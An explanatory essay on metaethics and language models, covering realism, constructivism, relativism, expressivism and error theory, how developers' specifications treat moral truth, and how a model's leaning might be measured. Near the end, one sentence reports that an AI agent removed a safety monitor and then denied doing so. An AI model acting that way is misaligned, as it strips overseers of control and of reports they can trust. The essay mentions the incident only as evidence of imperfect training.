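# What language models say about moral truth when their specifications take no position

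## What is a metaethical leaning, and how could a language model have one?

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are, whether they can be true, and what would make them true. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer such questions when users ask, and they give some answers more often than others. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, but some of these documents take no position on moral truth, so the source of this tendency is an open question. It is hard to investigate without knowing which answers a model could give.

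### Five positions on one sentence

Hardly anyone disputes the sentence "torturing someone for fun is wrong", but philosophers disagree about what kind of sentence it is and what, if anything, makes it true.

A moral realist holds that the sentence is true, and true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about torture. If everyone alive came to find the practice charming, everyone alive would be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the idea with a diamond. That the diamond consists of carbon does not depend on our opinion of it, and we could all be wrong about it. That it is worth $1,000 does depend on us, because if we all thought it worth more, it would be worth more. For the realist, the wrongness of torture is like the carbon. (The victim's pain is a mental state too, of course, and no realist has to deny that it matters. The independence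 is from opinions about the act.)

A constructivist also calls the sentence true, but on the grounds that agents would accept the prohibition after suitable reasoning, with no further moral fact behind their acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) shows that constructivists disagree about which reasoning is suitable, and that their answers affect whether the prohibition applies to everyone. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything must value the capacity for reason in themselves and in others or be incoherent, which rules out torture for everyone. Sharon Street, who starts from Hume, ties moral truth to what follows from an agent's own practical point of view, and she accepts the uncomfortable result that a torturer with perfectly coherent values might be making no mistake.

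A moral relativist holds that "torture for fun is wrong" is true or false only relative to a culture, a person or a standard, much as "it is raining" can be true in Bergen and false in Cairo at the same time. A relativist may well add that every actual culture's standards condemn torture for fun. The sentence would then be true wherever anyone says it, but its truth would still depend on those standards.

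An expressivist thinks that a moral sentence expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. A. J. Ayer gave a blunt version of this view in 1936, when he argued that saying stealing money is wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. This translation removes the word "wrong", and with it any question about whether wrongness exists. But moral sentences behave grammatically like factual ones. People can ask "Is torturing someone for fun wrong?", and they can say "if torturing someone for fun is wrong, so is paying a friend to do it" without expressing disapproval of either act. Later expressivists, including Simon Blackburn, who calls his view quasi-realism, have tried to show that they too can talk this way, and can even say "it is true that torture is wrong". If they succeed, an expressivist and a realist can sound alike until someone asks them what they mean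 by "true".

An error theorist agrees with the realist that "torture is wrong" is meant to state a fact, but thinks that neither it nor any other moral claim is true. The usual comparison is with an atheist's view of religion. The atheist agrees that "God loves you" is meant to state a fact, but thinks it is untrue because God does not exist. An error theorist can loathe torture and vote to ban it while denying that it has a property of moral wrongness over and above being cruel, painful and widely hated.

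### Moral truth and moral verdicts

All five of these people could refuse to torture anyone and support the same laws against it. Normative ethics is the study of which acts are right or wrong, and why, and people's views on it can in principle vary independently of their metaethics. Two members of a hospital ethics committee could vote the same way on every case for twenty years, even though one thinks the committee has been discovering moral facts and the other thinks it has been expressing commitments its members share. People can also share a metaethical view and disagree about which acts are wrong. Two realists who argue about eating meat agree that there is a fact of the matter, and each thinks the other is mistaken about it.

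Professional philosophers also treat metaethics and normative ethics as separate questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey that 1,785 academic philosophers completed in 2020. On metaethics, 62.1% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26.1% toward anti-realism. On normative ethics, 37.0% accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, 32.1% toward deontology (roughly, ethics built on duties) and 30.6% toward consequentialism (ethics built on outcomes). Realists outnumber the supporters of any one of these theories, so many realists must disagree with each other about what makes acts right.

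A developer can therefore train a model to refuse to help a torturer without settling any question about moral truth. For the same reason, a list of the acts a model condemns does not show which of the five positions it tends to express.

Being unsure about a moral question is different from holding a metaethical position. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts, but they need not believe that anyone can find them, so a realist can be unsure about every hard case. An assistant that replies "I'm not certain whether euthanasia is wrong" is expressing uncertainty about euthanasia without taking a position on the status of moral truth.

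Relativism is the opposite of absolutism, the view that moral claims hold without reference to any group or person, but it is often mistaken for the opposite of realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that different duties bind different castes and who, when asked why, says that this is simply how the universe is. That person is both a relativist and a realist. Many studies meant to measure whether ordinary people believe in objective morality seem, through the same confusion, to have measured whether they are absolutists. Ordinary people may not even have a settled view on realism. If so, the everyday moral writing from which language models learn may not contain one either.

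### Why constructivism is hard to place

Constructivist answers are the hardest to sort into "realist" and "anti-realist" because specialists disagree about whether constructivism is realist. David Copp and Mark LeBar read the view as realist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while Street and James Lenman read it as anti-realist. John Rawls, who brought the term into moral theory in 1980, offered constructivism as an alternative to both, and Korsgaard thinks it is a mistake to judge the view by that distinction.

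Much of this is a disagreement about the word "realism". On a minimal definition, a realist is anyone who thinks that moral claims can be true and that some of them are, and who therefore rejects both expressivism and error theory. Constructivists generally count as realists in this sense. The more demanding and more traditional definition also requires moral truths to be objective, which excludes most constructivists because they make moral truth depend on what agents would accept.

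Even the demanding definition leaves room for argument, because "depends on what agents would accept" is very different from "depends on what anyone thinks". If everyone alive approved of torture, as in the test that introduced realism, a Kantian constructivist would agree with the realist that they were all wrong, and would explain the error as bad reasoning. The test therefore does not separate realists from Kantian constructivists.

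Constructivism, the middle position, also faces a well-known argument that it is unstable, which Russ Shafer-Landau puts as a dilemma. If nothing constrains the reasoning that is supposed to construct moral truths, its results are arbitrary, and the agents might as easily have endorsed torture. If something does constrain it, such as a requirement to respect everyone equally, that requirement looks like a moral truth that nobody constructed, which would concede realism. Kantians answer that the constraints are part of reasoning itself, just as being fit to live in is part of being a house. That answer is still disputed. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) trace the uncertainty to a different gap, the lack of any clear constructivist account of what words like "ought" and "wrong" mean, and they set out to supply one. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, had already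 argued that constructivism is a metaethical position in its own right.

The survey of philosophers suggests how this affects a questionnaire. Besides the two-way question, Bourget and Chalmers asked a smaller group a finer one, which offered two kinds of realism, constructivism, expressivism and error theory, but not relativism. Constructivism drew 20.8%. Expressivism and error theory together drew about 16%, well below the 26% who had chosen anti-realism on the two-way question. The two realist options together drew at most 58%, compared with 62% for realism on the two-way question. The obvious reading is that constructivists split between realism and anti-realism when those were the only two sides to choose from, but the figures only suggest this, because the groups who answered the two questions were not identical. The correlations add little. Realism correlates negatively with expressivism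 (−0.47) and error theory (−0.38). Constructivism does not appear with realism in the list of strongest correlations, but neither does naturalist realism, which is a kind of realism by definition.

The difficulty is worse with language models, because the person scoring the answers often has to decide which category each one belongs to. One study could classify a model that regularly gives constructivist answers as realist, another as anti-realist, and a third, with a separate category for constructivism, as neither.

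### How a developer makes an assistant

Making an assistant takes two broad stages. In the first, the developer trains a network on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, tends to continue documents rather than answer questions. Given the opening of a lecture by a convinced realist, a good base model will continue in the lecturer's manner, and it will also finish a half-written student essay on why morality is relative to culture. The training data contains text in favour of all five positions, and which one the model produces depends a great deal on the text it has just been given.

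The second stage, post-training, uses example conversations, ratings of better and worse replies, and written rules to turn the base model into one that answers users in a fairly steady voice. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in *The Persona Selection Model*, the base model has learned to simulate many characters, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user is talking to something roughly like a character in a story that the model is writing. The account is useful, but Anthropic, which published it and makes Claude, questions in *The persona selection model* how complete it is, since post-training might also give a model goals that belong to no character. Anthropic is also unsure whether the account will still hold after longer and more intensive post-training.

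A specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, and it guides both post-training and evaluation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants and leaves open how to produce it. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution and uses it more directly in training. *Claude's new constitution* says that the constitution is a crucial part of training and directly shapes what Claude does, although Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

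Neither company claims that its model fully matches its specification. OpenAI lists several reasons a model may deviate from its specification. Training can lag behind the latest text or teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and no training process covers every case. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. These reasons all concern behaviour that the specification describes. A specification may also be silent on moral truth, neither adopting a metaethical position nor telling the model how to treat metaethical questions. The model still replies when a user asks whether morality is objective, and what it says must come from its two stages of training.

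### Stated leanings

A model's stated leaning is the metaethical position that it picks or expresses more often than the rival positions. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and a single answer shows very little about a model's leaning. Suppose a researcher asks a model a five-option question a hundred times, and it picks constructivism sixty times, realism thirty times and the other options ten times in total. Its stated leaning is constructivist for that question and those options. If constructivism were not on the list, those sixty answers would have to go to other options. If the answers were spread evenly across the options, the model would have no stated leaning.

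The hundred answers in this example respond to a direct question, but a leaning can also show in what a model assumes while discussing something else. For example, a user might write that her brother beats his dog and sees nothing wrong with it, and ask whether he is right. "No, he's mistaken" implies that a person can be mistaken about such a matter. "That depends on the values he grew up with" sounds relativist. Neither reply mentions metaethics, and the user is unlikely to notice the metaethical assumption in it.

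This indirect evidence is closer to how people really use assistants, but it is harder to interpret because people phrase moral claims as statements of fact whatever their metaethical view. A realist, a constructivist and a quasi-realist would all say "he's mistaken", and an error theorist might say it too, to avoid a philosophical discussion. The relativist-sounding reply is a little more informative, though it could equally be tact. The two kinds of leaning can also differ within a single model, which might tell a philosophy student that there are no objective moral truths and then tell the dog-beater's sister, without qualification, that cruelty is wrong. These answers need not contradict each other, since an expressivist could consistently give both, but neither kind can be used as a substitute for the other as evidence.

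A model can have a stated leaning without believing anything. The leaning is a pattern in text, and we can count how often a position appears without a theory of what produces it. Similarly, readers of *The Brothers Karamazov* can work out what Ivan thinks about God and morality without asking whether the book itself has beliefs. If Marks, Lindsey and Olah are right about the Assistant, its metaethics has much the same status as Ivan's. If they are wrong, and something in the network deserves to be called belief, we would explain the same count differently.

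It would be odd to require proof that a model has beliefs before discussing the assumptions in its moral talk. Expressivism, one of the five positions, holds that even human moral judgments are not beliefs, so if it is correct, they would not meet this requirement either.

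## What do developers' specifications say about moral truth?

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec at least six times since the first draft of May 2024, most recently on 29 October 2026. The clauses most relevant to moral truth cover objectivity and disagreement in general. They apply to questions about euthanasia and tax alike, and anyone who applies them to a question about euthanasia must first decide what sort of question it is.

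### The objective point of view

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first draft, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the model's default behaviours, near "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Because the instruction appears alongside advice against persuading people, "objective" probably has the sense newspaper editors give it, in which writers hear all sides and keep their own preferences out. Philosophers use the word for truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion, and only that sense would suggest moral realism. An anthropologist who thinks that all morality is relative to culture can still describe a people's marriage rules objectively in the editors' sense.

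Even in that sense, two people can follow the instruction faithfully and answer differently because they hold different views of what moral claims are. Suppose a user asks whether slavery was wrong. A realist would think "yes" is as objective an answer as "yes" to whether the Earth orbits the Sun. An expressivist of Ayer's kind would think "wrong" only adds the speaker's disapproval, so an objective answer can report only who condemned slavery and why.

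OpenAI's worked example for "Don't try to change anyone's mind" concerns a user who insists that the Earth is flat. In the exchange OpenAI marks as ideal, the model first mentions the scientific consensus, and when the user persists, it replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade. The reply marked as worse refuses to agree and cites the scientific evidence. OpenAI clearly did not regard the shape of the Earth as a matter of opinion, so a model's reluctance to press a point doesn't imply that there is no truth about it. Likewise, if a model answers a question about abortion with "that's for you to decide," the reply doesn't show whether the model treats moral questions as having true answers.

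Under the same clause, the model should still present the facts when they conflict with the aim of leaving people's views alone. This is harder to apply to a user who insists that there was nothing wrong with apartheid than to a flat-earther. If "apartheid was wrong" states a fact, the model should present it, but if it is only an opinion, the model should make the user feel heard and perhaps mention that most people disagree. OpenAI asked for public comments on this principle, including on how to determine what is factual, but its stated worry was misinformation.

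*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a review of the first draft, favoured separating facts from value judgments over giving both sides of everything. This would be an improvement for most purposes, but a moral realist would object that "apartheid was wrong" is both a value judgment and a fact. A rule that makes the model choose between the two labels therefore takes a position on moral truth.

### Truth-seeking and the spectrum of opinion

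In February 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec and gathered its guidance on honesty and objectivity under the heading "Seek the truth together". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents the revision as a defence of intellectual freedom and says the model should answer sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. The heading may cover only ordinary facts. If it also covers moral questions, it seems to imply that they have true answers, which would rule out error theory. Even then it would not commit OpenAI to moral realism, because a quasi-realist can also talk about seeking moral truth.

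According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a long commentary on the rewrite, the objective point of view has user-level authority, as does a rule that the model should present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. The principle that no topic is off limits ranks lower, as a guideline. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains the difference. A user, or a business building on the model, can override a user-level instruction only by explicitly asking for something else. A hint can override a guideline, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. In its March 2026 account of the document, OpenAI calls truthfulness and objectivity "anchors for trust and predictability" that should not change with the mood of a conversation.

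The spectrum rule matters most for moral questions. A spectrum has no point marked as correct, which suits a question such as how much a city should spend on parks. On capital punishment, the rule requires the model to describe the range of views and to present any part of it on request. It does not imply that all the views are equally good, since a moral realist can describe the whole debate fairly while thinking that one end of it is mistaken.

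Developers make most of their metaethical assumptions when they decide which questions call for a range of views. If they sort questions by how much people agree, the model gives a range of views on abortion and a plain answer on slavery. Realists, constructivists and relativists could all accept this, for different reasons. If developers instead separate facts from values, slavery falls into the same category as abortion, and the model also presents the views of slavery's defenders. Separating the two assumes that no value judgment is a fact, which realists deny. Sorting by agreement assumes much less, but a model trained on the opinions of 1750 would then have treated slavery as an open question.

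OpenAI's reasoning about the document comes closer to metaethics than the clauses do. In the March 2026 account, OpenAI says that even a very capable model needs written rules because models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". This is weaker than a denial of moral truth, since a question can have a correct answer on which people will never agree. OpenAI also contrasts ethics with mathematics, which has "objective success criteria". This could be a remark about whether answers can be checked. A mathematician can verify a proof, and nobody has an equivalent procedure for verifying that lying to a dying man is wrong, but the lack of a procedure does not show that moral questions have no correct answers.

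OpenAI also says that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in matters of ethics and values, which is harder to read neutrally. A Kantian constructivist such as Korsgaard would dispute this because she thinks that reasoning, done properly, yields moral requirements. Realists who think we find moral truths by reflection would dispute it too. Street, following Hume, would agree with it, as would most expressivists. Some realists could also accept it, on the grounds that seeing what is right takes experience or sympathy as well as intelligence. The sentence therefore leans somewhat toward anti-realism but is compatible with some forms of realism. It explains the company's policy to the public rather than instructing the model, so it may have no effect on what models answer.

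The account also gives a political reason for reticence. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and it does not want that role. Declining the role does not imply any position on whether moral truths exist.

McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that, according to OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, refusing to discuss a topic can be a way of pushing an agenda, and the model should not steer people through selective emphasis or omission. Both ideas concern what a model leaves out of its replies. The same reasoning may or may not apply to what a developer leaves out of a specification.

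### Where the balance stops

The Model Spec takes firm positions on some moral questions. OpenAI opens the October 2025 version with "red-line principles", which put human safety and human rights first and forbid any use of its models to facilitate genocide, torture, human trafficking, forced labour or child abuse, among other things. OpenAI presents these principles without a range of opinion or any suggestion that a user might disagree. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the newest version with the old one clause by clause, reports that the October 2026 revision left these principles unchanged.

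The red lines concern acts, though, and a user can ask a model about torture without wanting help with it. How the model should answer "is torture wrong?" depends on the clauses about objectivity, and its answer to "is that just your opinion?" should depend on them even more. Human rights also exist in law, through treaties that most governments have signed, so an error theorist can commit a company to respecting them without believing that they rest on moral facts.

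OpenAI's chain of command ranks instructions to settle which one wins in a conflict. OpenAI tells the model not to let a lower-ranking message change how it interprets a higher-ranking principle, and includes moral appeals among the examples. Even if a user makes a sound argument that breaking a rule would be right in a particular case, the model should keep to its reading of the rule, whose authority comes from its place in the ranking. This clause is compatible with moral realism, since a realist could have written it out of concern that a model in the middle of a conversation is a poor judge of which moral arguments are sound.

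OpenAI has also moved one moral aim from the model to the company. The 2024 draft listed "Benefit humanity" among the objectives guiding the model's behaviour. By March 2026, OpenAI described benefiting humanity as its own goal, which it does not want models to pursue autonomously. It also wants models to limit moral commentary in ordinary work. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. In the good reply, the model supplies the plan, while in the bad reply it first asks the user to justify the venture ethically. A model that follows this example will volunteer fewer moral judgments, so its everyday conversations will provide less evidence of its metaethics. The example gives no guidance on what such judgments mean.

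### From October 2025 to October 2026

Most of the revisions after the February 2025 rewrite have little to do with moral questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version added rules for agents (models that take actions such as running programs) and clarified parts of "Seek the truth together" after a public consultation. The October 2025 version expanded the guidance on mental health and emotional reliance, and the December version added principles for users under 18.

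The August 2026 version is less obviously relevant to moral truth. It clarifies how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. An easy case is a user asking why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. But a user might also ask "Why is it wrong to eat meat?", which has a moral premise. A model can treat that premise as false only if it assumes that moral claims can be false, which early expressivists denied. Letting the premise pass is also a choice, since the model would then explain why eating meat is wrong without having considered whether it is.

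The October 2026 version is a larger change. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The document now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". The release note copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* mentions adjustments to some defaults and the removal of most detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz objects to calling the deleted passages style. They included whole sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", which he thinks OpenAI should have given more weight. He still finds the new document philosophically similar to the old one overall.

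In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) says that under the new version the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Taking a side could mean arguing a case the user assigns or giving the model's own verdict. On the second reading, a user who asks GPT for its own view on whether there are moral truths may get one. The 2024 draft's instruction to inform and not to influence is harder to reconcile with giving a verdict. Permission to take a side does not determine which side the model takes, so that must depend on something else in its training.

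Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its models to understand and apply human values in unfamiliar situations, and that it counts following relevant social and professional norms as part of acting with care. Both statements let OpenAI avoid the question of moral truth. What humans value is a matter of psychology and history, which an error theorist could also study. Realists as well as relativists can follow local norms, for example by taking off their shoes in a mosque.

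Another new passage, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, is about what people would want on reflection and somewhat resembles constructivism. GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, because someone might on reflection regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made. The passage is about what people want, whereas constructivism is about what makes moral claims true. Street's version of constructivism is closer to the passage because it starts from the agent's own point of view. Even so, OpenAI's stated reason is the danger of paternalism, which someone holding any of the five positions could worry about.

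### Three kinds of reticence

A developer can avoid taking a position on moral truth by saying nothing, by stating agnosticism, or by telling the model to stay balanced. These approaches give the model different instructions and would affect its answers differently, though people tend to call all three "neutral".

A developer who says nothing about moral truth leaves the people who train the model without guidance on it. Suppose a rater has to choose between two answers to "is anything really right or wrong?": that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks, and that morality is a human creation. The rater will pick whichever seems better written or more sensible, and another rater might pick the other.

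A developer who states agnosticism makes a claim about knowledge. Its specification might read, "We do not know whether there are moral truths, and the model should not claim to know." Under this rule, a reply that asserts there are moral truths and a reply that denies it are both too confident. Some philosophers would say the developer is mistaken, because they think we do know that torture is objectively wrong.

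A developer who asks for balance regulates how the model behaves and makes no claim about what anyone knows. A lecturer with firm views can still teach a balanced course. Under a balance rule, the model should describe realism and its rivals fairly, in terms their supporters would recognise. Balance differs from agnosticism when the user then asks which view is right. An agnostic model would answer that nobody knows, while a balanced model can only keep describing the debate, decline to answer, or look for another instruction to follow.

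The Model Spec belongs mainly with the documents that ask for balance, but its instruction is general, and OpenAI's release notes and public accounts describe no separate rule for metaethical questions. Whether the instruction affects what a model says about metaethics therefore depends on whether someone notices that it applies. It clearly applies to the direct question "is morality objective?", which is contested because professional philosophers are split over realism. It hardly affects the assumptions that a model makes in passing. If a model replies "he's mistaken" about a man who beats his dog, a rater would not notice a perspective on metaethics in the reply. The Model Spec is therefore close to a silent specification on moral truth, although its general instruction covers direct questions.

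The Model Spec's balance rules have user-level authority, so an explicit instruction can override them. A questionnaire that tells a model to choose exactly one of five metaethical positions gives such an instruction, and a model that picks realism in response has not broken the rules. The questionnaire then measures whatever leaning the model has on a question where the Model Spec gives no direction. In an ordinary conversation without such an instruction, a model that follows the Model Spec would describe the debate and show little leaning.

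### From the document to the model

OpenAI's use of the document in training has changed since 2024. OpenAI first intended it as guidelines for researchers and for the trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's replies and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. The document would influence the model through those people's judgments, but OpenAI also planned to explore how far models could learn directly from the text. By March 2026 OpenAI described a mixture of techniques, because teaching a model to follow instructions is a different task from teaching it a personality or a sense of its own uncertainty. One of these is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers, and which OpenAI calls helpful but incomplete.

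OpenAI also tests models against the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of tests for how well models follow it. According to OpenAI, the suite tries to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible with a small number of representative scenarios. Newer models comply better than older ones, and OpenAI believes most of the improvement is real, although part of it comes from holding old models to policies written after their training. Because the suite can only catch violations of the document's assertions, it could miss a model's move from realism to relativism between releases, unless the change also made the model's answers less balanced.

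OpenAI treats training that teaches behaviour contrary to its specification as a serious bug. It values making the specification public partly because readers can then tell whether a behaviour is intended or a bug. A leaning toward moral realism is hard to classify as either, because OpenAI did not ask for it and it is not a failure under any of the specification's clauses.

The published text may also be incomplete. OpenAI says the October 2025 version may not include every detail, although it is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. In the March 2026 account, OpenAI adds that the document does not record every internal policy distinction. OpenAI could therefore have given its trainers more specific advice on moral questions without publishing it. There is no evidence that it did, but the possibility limits how confidently anyone can describe a leaning as unspecified.

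Models can also depart from the parts that OpenAI did write down. OpenAI usually aims the document at behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models, so some mismatch is deliberate, but the gap can be much wider. Constantin reports that with the October 2026 version, OpenAI again conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and said it was testing new ways to teach the five values. A week earlier, it had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. If training can fail this badly on conduct that OpenAI cares about a great deal, its document is weak evidence of what a model will say about a subject the document barely covers.

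### Other developers' documents

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions and tells the model which of them to follow. Mowshowitz describes it as a set of rules of action and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which the company announced in January 2026. He thinks the latest Model Spec widened the contrast. A document that asks a model to have a good character uses the word "good" in a way that a ranking of instructions can avoid, so it raises more directly the question of what, if anything, makes a character good. But the contrast is mostly one of normative ethics, between duties and virtues, and both realists and expressivists can ask someone to be honest and kind. This difference in style does not imply that the two companies' models differ in their views on moral truth. Showing that they do would take evidence from the models themselves.

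Microsoft joined the two companies in September 2026, when it published Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page draft that focuses on keeping meaningful human control over very powerful AI. Microsoft intends it to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, so it is unlikely to explain much about the answers of models tested so far.

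It is harder to say which large developers publish nothing comparable. Companies do not announce that they have no public specification, so a list of them would have to rely on searches that found nothing, and it could quickly go out of date, as Microsoft's draft shows. A company with no public specification still has to give its raters some instructions. If it keeps those private, outsiders cannot tell whether its models' views on moral truth were accidental or deliberate.

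## How can a model's view of moral truth be measured?

The easiest way to look for a stated leaning is to give a model a questionnaire that people have already answered, because its answers can be compared with theirs. For metaethics, the obvious choice is Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey of philosophers.

### The questions philosophers answered

Three of the survey's 100 questions concern moral truth. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives their wording and two percentages for each option. The higher percentage counts everyone who accepted or leaned toward the option, and the lower excludes those who also endorsed another option.

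| Question | Option | Accepted or leaned toward | Endorsed this option only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism? (1,719 answers) | Moral realism | 62.07% | 61.55% |
| | Moral anti-realism | 26.12% | 25.77% |
| Moral judgment: cognitivism or non-cognitivism? (1,636 answers) | Cognitivism | 69.25% | 68.15% |
| | Non-cognitivism | 20.72% | 19.87% |
| Morality: non-naturalism, naturalist realism, constructivism, expressivism, or error theory? (1,024 answers) | Non-naturalism | 26.56% | 24.22% |
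| | Naturalist realism | 31.64% | 28.13% |
| | Constructivism | 20.80% | 17.68% |
| | Expressivism | 10.64% | 8.20% |
| | Error theory | 5.27% | 3.91% |

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. Naturalist realists think moral facts are part of the natural world, as facts about suffering are, while non-naturalists think they are a separate kind of fact.

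The table shows the full wording, which includes no definitions. PhilPapers could leave them out because its respondents teach philosophy, but a model may answer using the wrong meaning of "realism".

The answer to any one question gives limited information about a model's view, even if the model understands the terms. "Anti-realism" on the two-way question covers both people who deny that there are moral facts and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who think there are moral facts that are not objective. Choosing "cognitivism" doesn't commit a model to moral truths either, since error theorists are cognitivists. The five-way question is the most informative, but it has no option for relativism, so a relativist model has to pick something else. It therefore makes sense to ask all three questions. Realism and cognitivism are fairly closely correlated among philosophers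 (0.6), and a model that answered the three questions with realism, non-cognitivism and error theory would probably be guessing.

The PhilPapers survey also let philosophers answer that a question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, that they were undecided, or that they accepted a combination of views. A forced choice removes these answers. On the five-way question, almost 18% did not endorse exactly one listed option. If a researcher makes a model pick exactly one, the fairest comparison is with the philosophers who did the same. Of those, 21.5% chose constructivism and 63.7% chose one of the two kinds of realism.

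The five-way figures come from a smaller and partly self-selected group. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, every participant received the questions on realism and cognitivism, but only one in six had to answer the five-way question, and others could volunteer. The volunteers made little difference to the results, since no option's share changed by more than about one and a half percentage points when the organisers counted only people who had to answer.

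### Must one of them be mistaken?

Most people have never heard of cognitivism, so psychologists who study ordinary views of morality can't simply ask whether people accept it. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, thought that asking whether morality is objective was also inadequate, because people could interpret the question in so many ways, so they asked about disagreement instead. Suppose someone denies a claim you think is true. You are treating the claim as objective if you conclude that at least one of you must be mistaken, and as subjective if you allow that neither of you need be.

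In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates rated how strongly they agreed with 26 statements about ethics, social convention, taste and plain fact, and marked each one as true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then picked five statements that the student felt strongly about, two of them ethical, and told the student that somebody else had disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither was mistaken, that the student might be mistaken, or something else. Goodwin and Darley combined the answers from both stages into a scale from 1 to 3. A student scored 3 for calling a statement true and the other person mistaken, and 1 for calling it an opinion and saying that possibly neither was mistaken.

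Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. Answers varied widely between the ethical statements, though. In the first stage, 61% of the students marked as true the statement that robbing a bank to fund a holiday is bad. Only 2% marked a statement permitting abortion as true, although the students agreed with it on average. Only 13 of the 50 treated all eight ethical statements alike. Answers were similarly uneven in a second experiment, which asked 76 students whether each statement could have a correct answer. For the bank robbery, 83% said yes, compared with 17% for assisted death.

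The easiest version to give a model does not involve the respondent's own opinions. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study in which two characters, John and Fred, disagree about whether an act is morally bad, and participants say whether one of them has to be wrong. Participants did not overwhelmingly say yes, and the more open to experience they were, the more often they said that neither had to be wrong. A researcher could tell a model that John thinks a certain bank robbery was morally wrong and that Fred, who knows all the same facts, thinks it was not, then ask whether at least one of them must be mistaken.

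The stipulation about shared facts is needed because people add details that a statement leaves out. Goodwin and Darley discarded seven of 102 responses because the students had imagined a situation other than the one described. One student, asked about gunfire on a crowded street, assumed that the person who disagreed was thinking of police officers chasing a criminal.

The model should also get some questions whose answers are not in doubt. Goodwin and Darley's factual statements included the claim that Boston is further north than Los Angeles, and their matters of taste included the claim that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. If a model replies that one of two people must be mistaken about Sinatra, its identical reply about the bank robbery is very weak evidence of its view of moral truth.

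Researchers can also ask in the first person, by having the model rate a statement and then telling it that someone disagrees. I expect this to be less reliable, especially if the user is the one who disagrees, because the model might say "neither of us need be mistaken" just to be polite.

The answer "Neither need be mistaken" is more informative than "One of them must be mistaken", which fits almost any metaethical view, as "he's mistaken" did in the case of the man who beats his dog. An error theorist would say that John is mistaken, since nothing is morally wrong, and even a cultural relativist would agree that one of them is mistaken if they belong to the same culture. "Neither need be mistaken" is hard to reconcile with realism or error theory, but it fits the view of a relativist who imagines two cultures, or of an expressivist of the older kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's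 *Moral Disagreement* explains that expressivism belongs to a family of views on which a moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes, such as two desires that cannot both be satisfied. For example, two people who want the last seat on a bus are in conflict, but neither has made an error.

The choice of moral claims can also affect the result. Pölzler argues that the early studies, properly interpreted, show that most people treat some moral issues as objective and others not. Beebe reports two patterns that Goodwin and Darley found in later work: people treat a moral claim as more objective when they think others share it, and they treat condemnations as more objective than praise. A model trained on human writing could easily have learned both patterns. If a researcher tests it only on claims about robbery and torture, its answers may appear realist when they actually depend on consensus.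 The test should therefore also include contested claims and claims that praise.

### Asking about morality in general

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, list ten reasons to doubt that the earlier tasks measured what psychologists intended. Some participants may have answered a question about the act, about whether anyone could know the answer, or about how many people agree. Others may have chosen an answer that counted as realist because the options left out their form of anti-realism.

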